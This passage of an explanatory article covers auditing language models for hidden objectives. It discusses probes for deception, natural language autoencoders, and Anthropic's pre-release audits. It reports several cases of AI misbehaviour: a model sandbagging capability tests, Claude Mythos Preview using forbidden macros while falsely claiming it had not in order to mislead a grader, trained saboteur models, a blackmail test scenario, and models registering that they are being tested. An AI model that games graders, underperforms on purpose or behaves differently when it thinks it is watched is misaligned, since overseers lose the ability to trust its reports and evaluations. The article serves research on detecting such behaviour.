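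On ordinary prompts, information from the autoencoder or the logit lens improved the guesses in most cases. The same information from the model before its secret training generally didn't help and sometimes made the guesses worse, so the useful signal came from the training and not from the topic of the conversation. The exception was the base64 model, because the original Llama could already decode some base64.

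When the researchers asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling let the auditor find it more than 90 per cent of the time for hidden instructions and for gender. Activation tools did better than the exchange alone but worse than those two methods. The researchers think this is because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not be in the activations. An auditor who reads activations should therefore choose prompts that make the model use what she is looking for. Nearly every method failed to find the secret word when the question was direct, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language helped.

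An earlier draft of the same study reported much better results for activation tools on the secret-word model. Its training data for the secret word and for gender contained no unrelated conversations, and the models' activations became biased towards the secret whatever the conversation was about. Cywiński and colleagues then added at least ten times as many unrelated examples, and the apparent advantage disappeared.

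That correction is a reason to suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations, whereas a tendency that develops over months of varied training might be more spread out. But planted behaviours could sometimes be harder to find, because researchers deliberately trained these models to withstand questioning, and a model with an unwanted behaviour that arose by accident may have had no such training.

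The advantage of prompting doesn't hold for every kind of secret either. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an auditing game on sandbagging, where models deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors couldn't identify those models from inputs and outputs alone.

### When most alarms are false

An auditor who knows what she is looking for can train a probe instead of searching. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used probes to detect when models were about to misbehave in response to planted triggers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to detect strategic deception. Both behaviors should be rare in ordinary use, which can make even an accurate probe unreliable.

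Suppose a probe flags 99 per cent of deceptive answers and 1 per cent of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 99 of the 1,098 flagged answers, or about 9 per cent, are deceptive.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 100,000 answers | Share of alarms that are correct |
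|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1,098 | 9.0% |
| 80% | 1% | 1,079 | 7.4% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 199 | 50% |
| 99% | 5% | 5,094 | 1.9% |

Missing a fifth of the deceptive answers hardly changes the share, while cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it to one half. The last row shows what could happen on unfamiliar data. An auditor sets the probe's threshold on one kind of text, such as everyday chat, but the false-alarm rate may be quite different for computer code or fiction. A probe that is trustworthy in one setting could therefore raise far too many false alarms in another, even if it still detects nearly every real case.

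A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it has the same error rates, it confirms 98 of the 99 correct alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 91 per cent of the confirmed alarms are correct. Two probes trained on the same examples and the same layer would probably share many mistakes, so asking a follow-up question or examining the model's actions would be a better second check.

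### Activations put into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary English. They adapt two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces an activation from it. Training makes the reconstructed activation ĥ as close as possible to the original *h*, and the researchers report

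fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A system that always returned the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Theirs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs improved the score with garbled text. The researchers therefore first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text that led up to each activation, and later penalise the verbaliser for departing from the style of those summaries. The score also depends most on whatever accounts for the most variance, so a description could score well even if it left out something like the hard property in Lampinen and colleagues' small networks.

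The new method did well in the hidden-objective game. Agents that could read the descriptions identified the objective without access to the training data, and the autoencoder's training text didn't include the Oxford documents either. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models. The descriptions mainly helped agents connect the individual habits to their cause, and didn't help them find many more of those habits.

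Two details limit this result. Descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but those from a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. The researchers added a clause to the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it.

The verbaliser was also a copy of the target, so its own weights contained information from the Oxford documents. A mention of reward-model bias could have come partly from the verbaliser rather than from the activation it was describing. This doesn't matter if the auditor only wants to discover the objective, but it does if she wants to conclude that the target was using the objective while it wrote the recipe. One could check by giving the same verbaliser activations from a model that was never trained on the documents and counting how often the descriptions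 still mentioned reward-model bias.

### Developers examining their own models

Anthropic has used these descriptions in audits of its own models before release. The most convincing case concerns early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one example, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", its most obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they confirmed this by finding such examples in the data.

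In another case, the researchers rigged a calculating tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and a separate method that traces the influence of features supported this. References to deception appeared only where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The conclusion about planning is less secure because it relies on the absence of earlier references, and the descriptions can leave things out.

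In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the instructions for one training task ruled out macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line declaring that it hadn't. Anyone reading the code could see the contradiction, but the descriptions of the model's activations also referred to a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. The model's written output mentioned neither the grader nor this motive.

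Anthropic has also tested its audit process as a whole. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag two harmless ones. The test wasn't specifically of activation tools, and the saboteurs hadn't been trained in concealment. Five models is also a very small sample. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both of these a quarter of the time.

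### Does the model register that it is being tested?

Anthropic has used the descriptions most systematically to check whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. If it does, good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real conversations. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included the claim that the scenario was constructed and manipulative.

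To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to being evaluated. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten evaluations, the model never mentioned being tested.

Their main comparison was with internal programming sessions, where they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure had detected the topic rather than a suspicion of being tested. With only 50 transcripts, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a score just above 5 per cent on an evaluation is weak evidence that the model suspected a test. The method also takes 50 descriptions per transcript, and any of them could be wrong. If the errors were independent, a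 false-alarm rate of 0.08 per cent per description would be enough to flag 4 per cent of transcripts.

As a further check, the researchers took a direction that separated prompts announcing a test from matched prompts without the announcement. Adding it to the model's activations raised the number of flagged transcripts, and subtracting it lowered the number. They also had Claude rewrite the test prompts to sound more like real requests, such as a chemistry question from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Across 11 evaluations, the rewritten prompts led to the same number of flags or fewer, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

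In the blackmail test, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did. The random positions often missed the few sentences in which the model mentioned a test, but even the descriptions from positions right next to those sentences didn't mention one. A transcript with no flags therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't register the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

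### A description can fit without being true

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the right activation. Suppose a description lists words the activation responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, removing the claim about softening bad news would not change the reconstruction score, and replacing it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class might hardly change it. An intervention could distinguish the two claims, because they predict different changes in the output.

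Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support the objection. Their descriptions often contained false statements about the input text, and these didn't become rarer as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true statement generally harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was noisy. All the statements tested were about the input, so anyone could check them by reading it. Šekrst and Geld note that nobody tested the statements an auditor wants, which are about what the model was doing with the input.

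The case studies also tested whether editing a description changed the model's output. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme a line with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits affect the output, but not that they reveal a belief. The edit might work like an extra instruction in the prompt.

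The researchers recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring words, treating them as hypotheses and testing them by other means. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was less cautious and said that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might take such a description as testimony, or its absence as proof of innocence. They add that independent tests are hardest to find for the behaviours that matter most. Researchers can check their findings against a hidden objective they planted themselves, but they have no known answer to check against in a commercial model.

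The same problem affects the results on awareness of being tested. An activation that represented only how artificial a prompt looks could also differ between tests and ordinary use, respond to the same steering and weaken when someone made the prompt more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly addressed this by including real conversations that automated filters had flagged as harmful, which can resemble safety tests. They found few signs of test awareness in those conversations. A stricter comparison would include real requests that look like exam questions and tests that read like everyday requests.
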